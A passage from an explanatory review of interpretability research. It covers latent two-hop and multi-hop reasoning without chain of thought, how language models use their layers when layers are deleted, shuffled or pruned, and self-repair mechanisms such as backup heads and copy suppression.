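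Their cleanest evidence comes from OLMo 7B, whose training data is public. In 110 cases, the model knew both facts at some point in its training and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered the combined question correctly in 13 of these cases, and in 12 of the 13 it had learned the single facts first. The first and last entities never appeared together in the training text, so the model can't have memorised the pairs. A small model can therefore do some latent reasoning, but it rarely does.

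Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out memorised pairs by using invented facts. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The training data also included two-hop questions and answers on 450 other invented couples. The models learned the single facts almost perfectly and could usually combine them in a chain of thought. Without a chain of thought, they did no better than chance on questions such as where Russ's spouse was born.

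Two attempted repairs on Llama 3 8B also failed. In one, the team trained the lower layers on the first facts and the upper layers on the second facts, so that a single pass would reach them in the right order. In the other, they trained layer 10 to represent the bridge entity. The wrong order of facts couldn't have been the whole problem, because if training had scattered the facts evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would have been in the right order by chance.

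The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, and also when only the first fact was invented. After learning that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, Llama 3 8B could sometimes name the language's creator. It got about 20 per cent of such questions right, but it could recall the real-world fact in only about 65 per cent of cases, so the 20 per cent understates how often it combined facts it had. No text links an invented person to the creator of Scala, so Balesni and colleagues regard this as definitive evidence of latent two-hop reasoning. They couldn't explain why one real fact makes such a difference.

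By January 2026, the best models could do far more. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. One three-hop question asks for the flower of the state that joined the Union in the position matching Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state, and its flower is goldenrod. Greenblatt chose the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5 per cent of the time.

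| Model | Two-hop | Three-hop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model Greenblatt tested was at or near chance on four-hop questions. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro include a gain from filler tokens. Without them, Gemini got 46 and 18 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt suppressed it by starting the model's answer for it, and counted any response that contained reasoning as wrong. He sees a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without this showing in the response.

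Scores have risen a lot since GPT-4, so models released after January 2026 may well do better. Progress isn't uniform, though, since Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4. Scores also depend on which facts are chosen. On two-hop questions about facts that Greenblatt thought more prominent, Opus 4's score rose from 31 to 52 per cent, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60 to 53.

### What one more dependent step costs

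Greenblatt also tested questions in which the lookups don't depend on each other. For example, a model can look up uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death in parallel and then add them. Opus 4.5 got 86 per cent of these questions right, and Gemini 3 Pro got 89 per cent. In a harder version, the model had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum. The facts came from nearly the same collection, but the last lookup couldn't start until the model had the sum. Opus 4.5's accuracy fell to 7 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro's to 36 per cent.

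Chaining facts is hard partly because of the number of dependent steps, but also because recalling facts from the weights in the middle of a chain seems to be much harder than reading them from the prompt. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table of the possible answers for each hop, so that it could read the facts instead of recalling them. When he also repeated the problem and the tables, the model completed two and three hops perfectly and four hops more than 75 per cent of the time. Repeating the text doesn't add layers, so a four-hop chain can fit into one pass of this model. It may not need four steps in a row, because a model can merge neighbouring tables in parallel, much as it can merge shuffles in the cup game.

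### A bridge entity that arrives too late

Biran and colleagues looked for the two hops inside six models. They used *Patchscopes*, a method that copies an activation into a second prompt designed to make the model name and describe an entity. If the model then describes John Lennon, the activation contained information about him.

When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, Patchscopes first detected the bridge entity around layer 9 on average, at the end of "Imagine", and the final answer around layer 13.5, at the end of the prompt. Between these stages, attention carried information from the first position to the second.

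The timing was worse when the model knew both facts but couldn't combine them. The bridge entity first appeared around layer 12, but important information was moving to the last position as early as layer 7.5. The model may therefore pass on its intermediate result before it is ready. However, the bridge entity appeared later in failures than in successes in only four of the six models, and it appeared slightly earlier in the other two.

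A model can fail if it identifies the bridge entity only after the layers that could look up the second fact have run. To test this, Biran and colleagues developed *back-patching*. They recorded an activation from a later layer, inserted it into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the pass continue. Layers that had already run could then use the later result. This corrected between 32 and 66 per cent of failures, depending on the model and the position.

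These figures are best cases, because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some corrections may be luck. Back-patching also lets the model retry the first hop, so a success doesn't prove that the second lookup came too late. Still, the corrections show that the model's existing weights can often produce the answer if some layers run again.

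Pan and colleagues describe a more permanent fix that lets lower layers read the results of higher layers at other positions. This substantially improved accuracy on chained questions.

### Why one copy of a fact isn't enough

Researchers can trace the mechanism more completely in small networks trained from scratch. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an 8-layer transformer on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 invented entities and many two-hop combinations of them. The network fitted its training data within about 14,000 steps, but at that point it got at most 9 per cent of new combinations right. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it got nearly all of them right, which is another case of grokking.

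In the trained network, the layers up to layer 5 find the bridge entity, and the layers above look up the second fact. The upper layers can't use facts stored in the lower ones, so the network needs a second copy of every fact it uses in the second hop.

Two copies still take less storage than memorising the combinations. In one of the team's setups, training included 273,600 combinations, so a network that memorised them along with the single facts would store about 314,000 entries. Storing each single fact twice takes at most 80,000 entries. Wang and colleagues think this saving is why training eventually favours the two-stage mechanism. The serial algorithm is more compact here, even though the fixed stack of layers makes it up to twice as large as it would otherwise be.

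The network doesn't make a second copy of a fact that appears only by itself in training. The team kept 5 per cent of the facts out of all two-hop training examples. Even after 2 million training steps, the network couldn't answer any question that chained two of those facts.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, published an explanation of this failure in August. They used the same kind of network and data, but tested the two hops separately:

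| First fact | Second fact | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in chains | Seen in chains | Learned |
| Seen only alone | Seen in chains | Learned later |
| Seen in chains | Seen only alone | Not learned |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Not learned |

Whether the network can chain the facts depends on how it learns the second one. If it is trained on the fact that Lennon's spouse is Ono in isolation, the lower layers look up Ono and the upper layers only have to turn this result into an output token. This doesn't train the upper layers to take Lennon as an intermediate result and look up his spouse.

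A further test supports this explanation. For single facts, Zhang and colleagues could predict the final activation almost perfectly by multiplying the layer 5 activation by one fixed matrix. The predictions were much less accurate for two-hop questions, where the upper layers still have to do a lookup.

If this explanation is right, two repairs should work, and both did help. Zhang and colleagues gave the upper layers extra training on the neglected facts, presented as activations instead of tokens, and accuracy improved substantially. Running the same four layers twice also helped, because one copy of a fact can then be used for both hops. On facts from Wikidata, these looped networks got between 62 and 79 per cent of new combinations right when the second fact had appeared in training only on its own.

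This may solve the puzzle that Balesni and colleagues left open. In their successful experiment, the invented fact came first and the real fact second. Pretraining probably included many chains with facts about Scala as the second step, so the model's upper layers may already be able to look those facts up. It included no chains that ended in an invented fact. The same reasoning fits the high scores on questions where the intermediate answer is a country.

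It doesn't explain why storing the second facts in the upper layers failed to help. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model represents a bridge entity one way when producing it as an answer and another way when reading it as input. The upper layers may have learned to look up Hay's birthplace from the token "Hay", but not from the internal result of looking up Russ's spouse. In Zhang and colleagues' looped networks, the same weights process both forms, so the two had to become more similar.

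A four-hop chain would need usable facts at three successive depths after the first lookup. Pan and colleagues cite a finding that the training data needed for latent reasoning grows exponentially with the number of hops. That could explain the poor four-hop scores even in models with enough layers.

### When the answer appears before the bridge entity

In all these accounts, the model resolves one hop after another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found a pattern that doesn't fit. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions of up to four hops, using only cases in which the model answered the question and all its parts correctly. They recorded the first layer at which each entity became readable, looking for the bridge entity at the last token of the question's subject and for the final answer at the end of the prompt. The averages were:

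| Model and questions | First bridge entity | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, two hops | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B, three hops | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, four hops | 5.61 | 4.24 |
| GPT-J, four hops | 5.37 | 9.47 |

On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity, which shouldn't happen if the model has to find the bridge first. Liu and colleagues call this *layer-order inversion*.

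On average, two-hop questions show no inversion, and GPT-J shows none relative to the first bridge entity. Even in Llama 3 8B, one of the filters that discard descriptions unrelated to the question nearly eliminates the four-hop gap, leaving averages of 5.93 and 5.76. Results for individual questions are more mixed than the averages. When both entities were readable in Llama 3 8B, the answer came first in 37 per cent of two-hop questions and 70 per cent of four-hop questions.

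To explain this, Liu and colleagues suggest that a model adds up several routes to the answer. In simplified form:

P(answer) ≈ P(step-by-step route) × P(every step succeeds) + P(direct route) × P(answer by the direct route) + other routes

On the direct route, the wording at the end of the question brings up likely answers before the model has found the bridge entities. Later attention layers then select among them. The early signal would work much like the heuristics in arithmetic. The formula is a way of thinking about the model, and Liu and colleagues don't estimate its terms.

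The case for this depends on whether the model uses the early answer. Patchscopes can produce noisy descriptions from shallow layers, which may mention a common country or city by chance. Since the measure records the first layer that succeeds, a single chance match can make the recorded layer too early. The bridge entity may also be present before Patchscopes can read it. Biran and colleagues found it at the end of the first hop in only 46 per cent of the questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly.

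Liu and colleagues therefore ran a causal test. They added noise to the subject of the question, stored the resulting activations, and inserted them one at a time into a normal run. In GPT-J, replacing early activations at the last few positions reduced the probability of the right answer more than replacing those at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, replacing activations at the last positions had a much weaker effect than replacing those at the subject. The early signal therefore seems to matter least in the model with the clearest inversion. Even in GPT-J, the test can't isolate the effect of the early answer because it replaces everything in an activation.

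Lindsey and colleagues made a more specific intervention in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they swapped Texas for California, and the result is evidence for the step-by-step route. But the model can use that route and the shortcut at the same time, because both can add to the score of the same answer.

Shortcuts may also explain much of the inversion. Llama 3 8B answered about a third of Liu and colleagues' four-hop questions correctly, while Greenblatt found that much stronger models scored at or near chance on four-hop questions he had designed to leave little room for shortcuts. The comparison is rough because the two sets cover different facts, but it suggests that many of Llama's correct answers came from direct associations, which would not require the model to find the bridge entities first.

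## How trained models use their layers

When Llama 3 8B answered a two-hop question correctly, the final answer became readable around layer 13.5 of 32, so more than half of the layers come later. Several groups have studied what these later layers do, and whether models build long chains of computation or repeat similar work from layer to layer.

### Deleting and shuffling layers

The simplest way to test what a layer contributes is to remove it and see how the model's predictions change. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped two adjacent ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy, except when the change involved the first layer, which ruined their accuracy.

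Swapping two adjacent middle layers did less damage than deleting one. A swap keeps both layers' contributions but stops the later layer from using the earlier one's output, so neighbouring layers probably depend little on each other. The swap does not rule out serial computation across more distant layers, because layer 20 still runs after layer 10.

From these and other experiments, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages with fuzzy boundaries:

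| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization (first layers) | Join pieces of words and names into units | Deletion is catastrophic, and attention stays close to the current token |
| Feature engineering (rest of the first half) | Build up features of the context | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress toward the next token |
| Prediction ensembling (from about halfway) | Turn features into candidate tokens through many components at once | MLPs matter more, and neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
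| Residual sharpening (last layers) | Remove features that add noise to the prediction | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged stretches of middle layers, mainly in Llama 2 7B. Running the layers in random order did less damage than reversing them. Running them all in parallel on the same input and averaging the results did more damage than reversing them, but less than skipping them. The layers therefore contribute something useful even when they receive inputs they never had in training.

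Running layers in parallel reduced most scores gradually. The main exception was GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, where scores fell steeply. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that some reasoning within a forward pass depends on the order of the layers.

Replacing every middle layer with a copy of the centre one hurt performance the most. Sun and colleagues conclude that the layers have different functions. This is plausible, but repeating one update many times might also push the residual stream too far in one direction, which would explain why using copies hurt performance more than removing the layers.

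In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) removed the block of layers that changed the direction of the residual stream least, then briefly retrained the model to repair the damage. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, held up until the share of layers removed reached a threshold, then fell to the level of guessing. The threshold was 45 to 55 per cent in Llama 2 models, 35 per cent in Mistral 7B, 25 per cent in Phi-2 and 20 per cent in Qwen models. But Llama 2 70B's scores on GSM8K, a test of school maths, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell as soon as the team removed any layers.

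### A drop halfway through the model

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured what each layer adds, mainly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. They defined a layer's relative contribution as the length of the vector it adds divided by the length of the stream it receives:

contribution of layer l = ‖aₗ + mₗ‖ / ‖hₗ‖

Here a is the output of the layer's attention, m is the output of its MLP, and h is the stream before the layer. On ten GSM8K problems, the contribution was steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. Before this drop, most layers added vectors that pointed partly against the stream, which erases information, while the layers after it mostly strengthened what was already there.

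Small additions can still matter, so the team also skipped each layer in turn and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half changed those contributions little, but it affected the model's output about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. Skipping a second-half layer only at earlier positions had almost no effect on later tokens. The second-half layers seem to adjust the current prediction without producing results that other layers or tokens reuse.

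The architecture explains part of this, because only the few layers above a late layer can use its output, but it doesn't explain a sharp drop at layer 40, when 40 layers remain. The result fits the arithmetic neurons in Llama 3 8B, which sit in the second half of the model and add up evidence for one answer at the last position.

### Harder problems at the same depth

If a model solves problems step by step within a pass, problems with more steps should use later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a *depth score*, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect e on later positions:

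d = Σ l · eₗ / Σ eₗ

If only layers 10 and 30 had an effect, and their effects were equal, the score would be 20. The team computed it for 20 problems at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and for 20 questions at each number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of chained factual questions. The score didn't rise with difficulty or number of hops.

The MATH and MQuAKE results are weaker evidence against step-by-step computation across layers than they seem. A harder MATH problem may need a longer written solution rather than more depth per token. On MQuAKE, the score counts only effects on later positions, so it could miss a second lookup at the position that outputs the answer. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer appeared at that position.

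The team also trained linear maps to predict the activations of the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 28-layer 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, such as layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 24 of the larger one. The larger model therefore seems to spread similar computation over more layers instead of adding new kinds of computation at the end.

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) extended these tests to Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes and located the layer at which the model switches from erasing to strengthening. The 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B switched at layer 43 on HellaSwag and at layer 46 on both GSM8K and the much harder AIME competition. A version trained to write long chains of thought switched at layers 42, 42 and 46 on the same benchmarks. Hu and colleagues conclude that such models reason better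 by writing more rather than by computing more deeply for each token.

Hu and colleagues' other measures give very different depths. On GSM8K, the intermediate predictions of Qwen2.5-32B didn't come close to the final one until layer 57 or 59, depending on the measure. One could therefore say the model uses either 73 or 94 per cent of its depth. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are somewhat unstable.

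Other studies did find that depth use varies. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) decoded each layer's prediction with a linear translator that other researchers had trained for that layer. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 per cent of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, and later layers changed about 80 per cent of those predictions. Correct function words and punctuation appeared in earlier layers than correct nouns and verbs. In names made up of several tokens, the first token took the most layers to predict.

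Gupta and colleagues also found two phases in how models answer multiple-choice questions. They took activations from a question about whether a text was positive or negative and inserted them into an MMLU question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when the activations were inserted in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they were inserted in later layers. Apparently the model collects the valid options in early layers and chooses between them in later ones.

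Either kind of computation could explain why easy tokens settle early, since a sum of cues also produces a clear winner sooner when the cues agree. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) offers a closer test, using chains of relations. As the chains got longer, models used more layers to combine information across tokens. In GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on the task, the effect was strongest when training didn't also have to preserve general language ability. Csordás and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch on mathematics used more depth for later steps, while a fine-tuned Llama mostly didn't. Transformers can therefore learn to use more depth on harder inputs, even if pretraining on general text produces little of this.

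### Averaging by similar layers

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, propose that most layers reduce error by averaging. They fitted a formula to about 200 data points from Chinchilla, a family of language models from DeepMind:

loss = a / widthᵅ + b / depthᵝ + c / dataᵞ + a fixed minimum

The best value for β was 1.2 ± 0.3, which is consistent with 1. Doubling the number of layers therefore roughly halves the depth term and leaves the other terms unchanged.

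Independent estimates produce exactly this pattern. Suppose that the right value is 10 and that several layers each estimate it. All the estimates are 1 too high because of a shared error, and each is also 2 too high or 2 too low at random. A single layer gives 13 or 9, so its squared error is 9 or 1, which averages 5. With L layers, each random error counts for only 1/L of the average, and the random part of the squared error is L × (2/L)² = 4/L:

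| Layers | Shared part | Random part | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derived the same split for a simplified transformer, whose loss fell as the formula predicts. In the paper's main experiments, though, every layer read the same fixed context, so the layers could do little except average.

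Liu and colleagues found that the middle layers of Pythia-410M rotated the residual stream by similar small angles for 99.6 per cent of tokens. If each layer handled a different level of abstraction, the stream should have stopped changing early for simple inputs, but this happened almost only for the first tokens in documents. In deeper Pythia models, each layer made smaller changes to the stream, roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers.

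Small steps could also mean that the layers follow one smooth path, like a simulation with a finer time step. To distinguish this from averaging, the team trained small networks to imitate a 128-layer network. When all layers of the large network had the same weights, its path was smooth, and the loss of the fully trained imitators was roughly proportional to one over their depth cubed. When each layer had its own random weights, the loss was proportional to one over depth, and successive updates pointed in nearly unrelated directions. Language models look more like the network with different weights in each layer.

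Liu and colleagues assumed the form of their loss formula instead of deriving it, and can't rule out other mechanisms that would give the same curve. Averaging is also compatible with a short serial procedure. When Pythia-12B processes "The Space Needle is in downtown", they found that an early group of layers retrieves information about the Space Needle and a later group extracts "Seattle". Each group may average over its own layers, in which case adding layers would make each stage more accurate without adding stages.

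### Normalisation and training method

Underused depth might mean that predicting text needs few serial steps, or that standard training fails to use the layers. One suspected cause is *pre-layer normalisation*. In this standard design, each layer reads a rescaled copy of the stream but adds its output to the unscaled stream, which keeps growing.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple estimate of this growth. If each layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the squared lengths add up, so the stream has length √L after L layers. A perpendicular update of length 1 then turns the stream by about 27 degrees after 4 layers, when its length is 2, but by only about 7 degrees after 64 layers, when its length is 8. Late layers could compensate with larger weights, but most training methods penalise large weights.

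Researchers call the resulting weakness of late layers the *curse of depth*. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, measured it in models that differed only in depth. They counted a layer as effective if replacing it with its best linear approximation raised the loss by more than 10 per cent:

| Layers | Effective | Weak | Perplexity (lower is better) |
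|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 13 | 3 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 15 | 9 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 18 | 14 | 13.47 |

Adding 20 layers thus produced six more effective layers, though the exact counts are uncertain because the paper's text gives the 12-layer model a score of 0.75, while these counts imply a score of 1. Muhtar and colleagues then combined several changes that make the computation sparser, such as stronger weight decay. In a 32-layer model, this made the layers more effective and raised accuracy on other tasks by 4.6 points.

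In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) grew a shallow model to 24 layers during training by repeatedly inserting copies of four middle layers. An ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters came close to its final accuracy on a variable-assignment task by layer 18, whereas the grown models' accuracy kept rising up to the last layer. The better of the two growth methods raised the score on maths word problems from 13.8 to 18.6 per cent, with the same loss on ordinary text.

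The grown and ordinary models had the same size and training text, so the task alone can't explain why ordinary models make little use of their late layers. But their losses were also equal, so deeper computation gave no measurable gain in average next-token prediction, which may be why ordinary training doesn't produce it.

Growth of the residual stream is probably not the whole cause either. Kapl and colleagues tested LayerNorm scaling, which limits this growth by shrinking the inputs to later layers, and found that it did not increase depth use. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that models with this method got worse beyond 96 layers, while standard pre-normalised models improved up to 256 layers and got worse at 512. *DepthBench* (2026) finds that deep layers stay distinct with some newer residual stream designs but become increasingly similar in other architectures.

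### Layers that matter on rare inputs

A layer can look useless on average and still be essential for a few inputs. Suppose deleting a layer changes nothing on 999 of 1,000 tokens but raises the loss by 5 on the remaining one, cutting the correct token's probability to less than 1 per cent of its former value. The average loss rises by only 0.005, which is easy to miss in a model with a loss of about 2.

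Such errors add up in long answers. If a deletion causes one fatal mistake per 100 tokens, a 100-token solution is right only 37 per cent of the time. This may partly explain why Gromov and colleagues saw GSM8K scores fall at once while the loss on ordinary text rose slowly. It can't be the full explanation, because MMLU scores held up even when the pruned model wrote out a chain of thought.

Models get worse at mathematics when layers are removed, but this doesn't prove that those layers run a serial algorithm. Removing part of a bag of heuristics would also cause arithmetic mistakes, and Sun and colleagues traced one failed GSM8K answer to what looked like an arithmetic error. The damage from changing the order of the layers is better evidence for serial steps.

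Csordás and colleagues tried to detect rarely used layers by recording each layer's largest effect instead of its average. But a sample of 20 problems has only a 2 per cent chance of including a type of problem that occurs once in a thousand. Deleting a layer can also understate its role, even if the model uses it all the time, because later components may make up for its absence.

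## Redundant components and self-repair

Researchers first saw later components compensate for a missing one in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model finishes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". They measured success by how far the right name's score exceeded the other name's, using *logits*, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The margin averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time.

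The 26 heads in the circuit carry out a short serial algorithm, with several heads working on each step. Early heads detect that "John" appears twice. Heads in layers 7 and 8 use this to steer later heads away from "John". Three *name-mover heads* in layers 9 and 10 then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

When the team ablated all three name movers, the margin fell by only 5 per cent. Eight other heads, which they called *backup name movers*, had taken over the copying. Before the ablation, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured "John".

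Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this handover more closely. On their prompts, removing the name movers reduced the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest. Removing other sets of three heads of similar importance didn't trigger the same backups, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

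The 0.57 means the backups were already contributing the equivalent of a fifth of the margin before anything was removed.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They compared two measures of a layer's importance. Its *direct effect* is what its output adds to the answer's logit if everything else stays fixed. Its *total effect* is how much the logit changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers react.

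For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because an ablation should also disrupt later layers that use the missing output. When the team ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. They named this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that regrows its heads. Late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

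In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on ordinary text and found *self-repair* in several model families. The repair was incomplete, and even for the same head it varied widely from token to token. Sometimes removing a head improved the prediction.

### A head that adds 3 logits but costs only 1

Suppose a head adds 3 logits to the right answer, but ablating it lowers the answer's logit by only 1. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect:

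self-repair = −1 − (−3) = 2

In two hypothetical networks, a head adds 3 logits, but removing it lowers the output logit by only 1. In the first, a later component subtracts 2 logits whenever the head adds 3. In the second, a later component adds 2 logits only when the head is missing. The 1-logit drop therefore doesn't show that the head contributes only 1 logit, or that a duplicate contributes the other 2.

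| Intervention | Network with a suppressor | Network with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 − 2 + 4 = 5 | 3 + 0 + 2 = 5 |
| Ablate the head | 0 + 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Ablate the later component | 3 + 0 + 4 = 7 | 3 + 0 + 2 = 5 |
| Ablate both | 0 + 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 |

The last number in each sum is the contribution of everything else. Ablating the head gives the same result in both networks, but the suppressor network has no duplicate. Its head adds 3 logits, and the later component normally removes 2 of them. In the backup network, the head contributes the full 3 logits, but ablating it hides most of that contribution. To tell the networks apart, one must also ablate the later component, both alone and together with the head.

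Gaps of this size occur in real models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) stored the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision. Those heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the margin between the names fell by only 0.54.

### Four mechanisms

**Backup heads.** The name movers' output normally makes the backup heads attend less to the name. Without the name movers, the backups attend to it more and copy it. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found this connection in the model's weights. It is less clear exactly what the backups respond to. Most of them reacted little when the team removed only the part of the output that directly promotes the name, so some other part must matter.

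**Copy suppression.** Some heads do the opposite of copying and lower the logit of the word they attend to. After "All's fair in love and", early parts of GPT-2 small predict another "love". Head 7 in layer 10 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues attribute 76.9 per cent of this head's effect on ordinary text to copy suppression. In the name task, the head suppresses "Mary" because the name movers promote it, so removing the name movers weakens the suppression. This head and a similar one in layer 11 account for 39 per cent of the self-repair in that task.

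**Erasing neurons.** Rushing and Nanda found that individual MLP neurons can also compensate for a missing head. These neurons partly cancel the head's contribution when it is present and cancel less when it is removed. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons per layer, but on over 40 per cent of the tokens where a head mattered most, the single most helpful neuron restored 10 per cent of that head's direct effect. The helpful neurons change with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten most helpful on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

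**Layer normalisation.** Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head often shortens the stream, which makes every remaining contribution larger. If S′ is the value after the ablation, then:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

If an answer has a logit of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The drop is less than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component has taken over. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation offsets 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average in many layers.

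Gupta and colleagues measured how these mechanisms combine in GPT-2 XL. After they ablated the ten strongest name-copying heads, self-repair restored 0.97 logits. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 logits of this and normalisation for about 0.14. The remaining 0.51 came from all the other heads and MLP layers, which include backups and erasing neurons.

### Switches or counterweights

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the components behind self-repair push against the main signal all the time, and that ablation releases them rather than switching them on as backups. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict.

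Instead of deleting these neurons, they varied the neurons' signal gradually and measured what each later component contributed:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite signal. "Own" is what the component contributes without the signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. A component with a negative γ is a *counterweight*. For one neuron in Gemma 2 9B, the fitted values on true statements are −0.33 for "own" and −0.73 for γ. The neuron lowers the right verdict by 1.06 with the normal signal and by 0.33 without the signal, and raises it by 0.40 when the signal is reversed.

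Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten later heads tested, including five backups, were also counterweights. The copy-suppression head had the strongest response, seven times that of the next head. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the repair checked in the true-or-false task.

The evidence for a straight line is weaker than the evidence against a switch. A curve predicted the held-out measurements better than a line did, and all of those measurements lay between the points used for fitting. The results are also averages over prompts, so components that switch on at different levels for different prompts could still produce a gradual slope.

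Something similar happens between whole layers, even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream during ordinary passes. In five of seven model families, the two updates pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If the updates are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion.

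### Self-repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues ran the name task on six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. When ablation removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution, the smallest model restored about 0.55 logits, leaving it slightly better than before the ablation, while the largest restored only about 0.12.

One reason is that the 12B model has less suppression to release. Copy suppression removed 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model. In the four smaller models, the margin rose above its final value in the middle layers and then fell, so later suppression may be correcting an early overshoot. The two largest models showed no overshoot.

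The 12B model still has backup heads. When the team stopped its most responsive heads from reacting, the damage grew by 0.30 logits. Covering 90 per cent of the helpful response took 34 heads in the 12B model and one in the 1B model. The 12B model's net response was still small, perhaps because other heads reacted in the wrong direction, though the team hasn't tested this.

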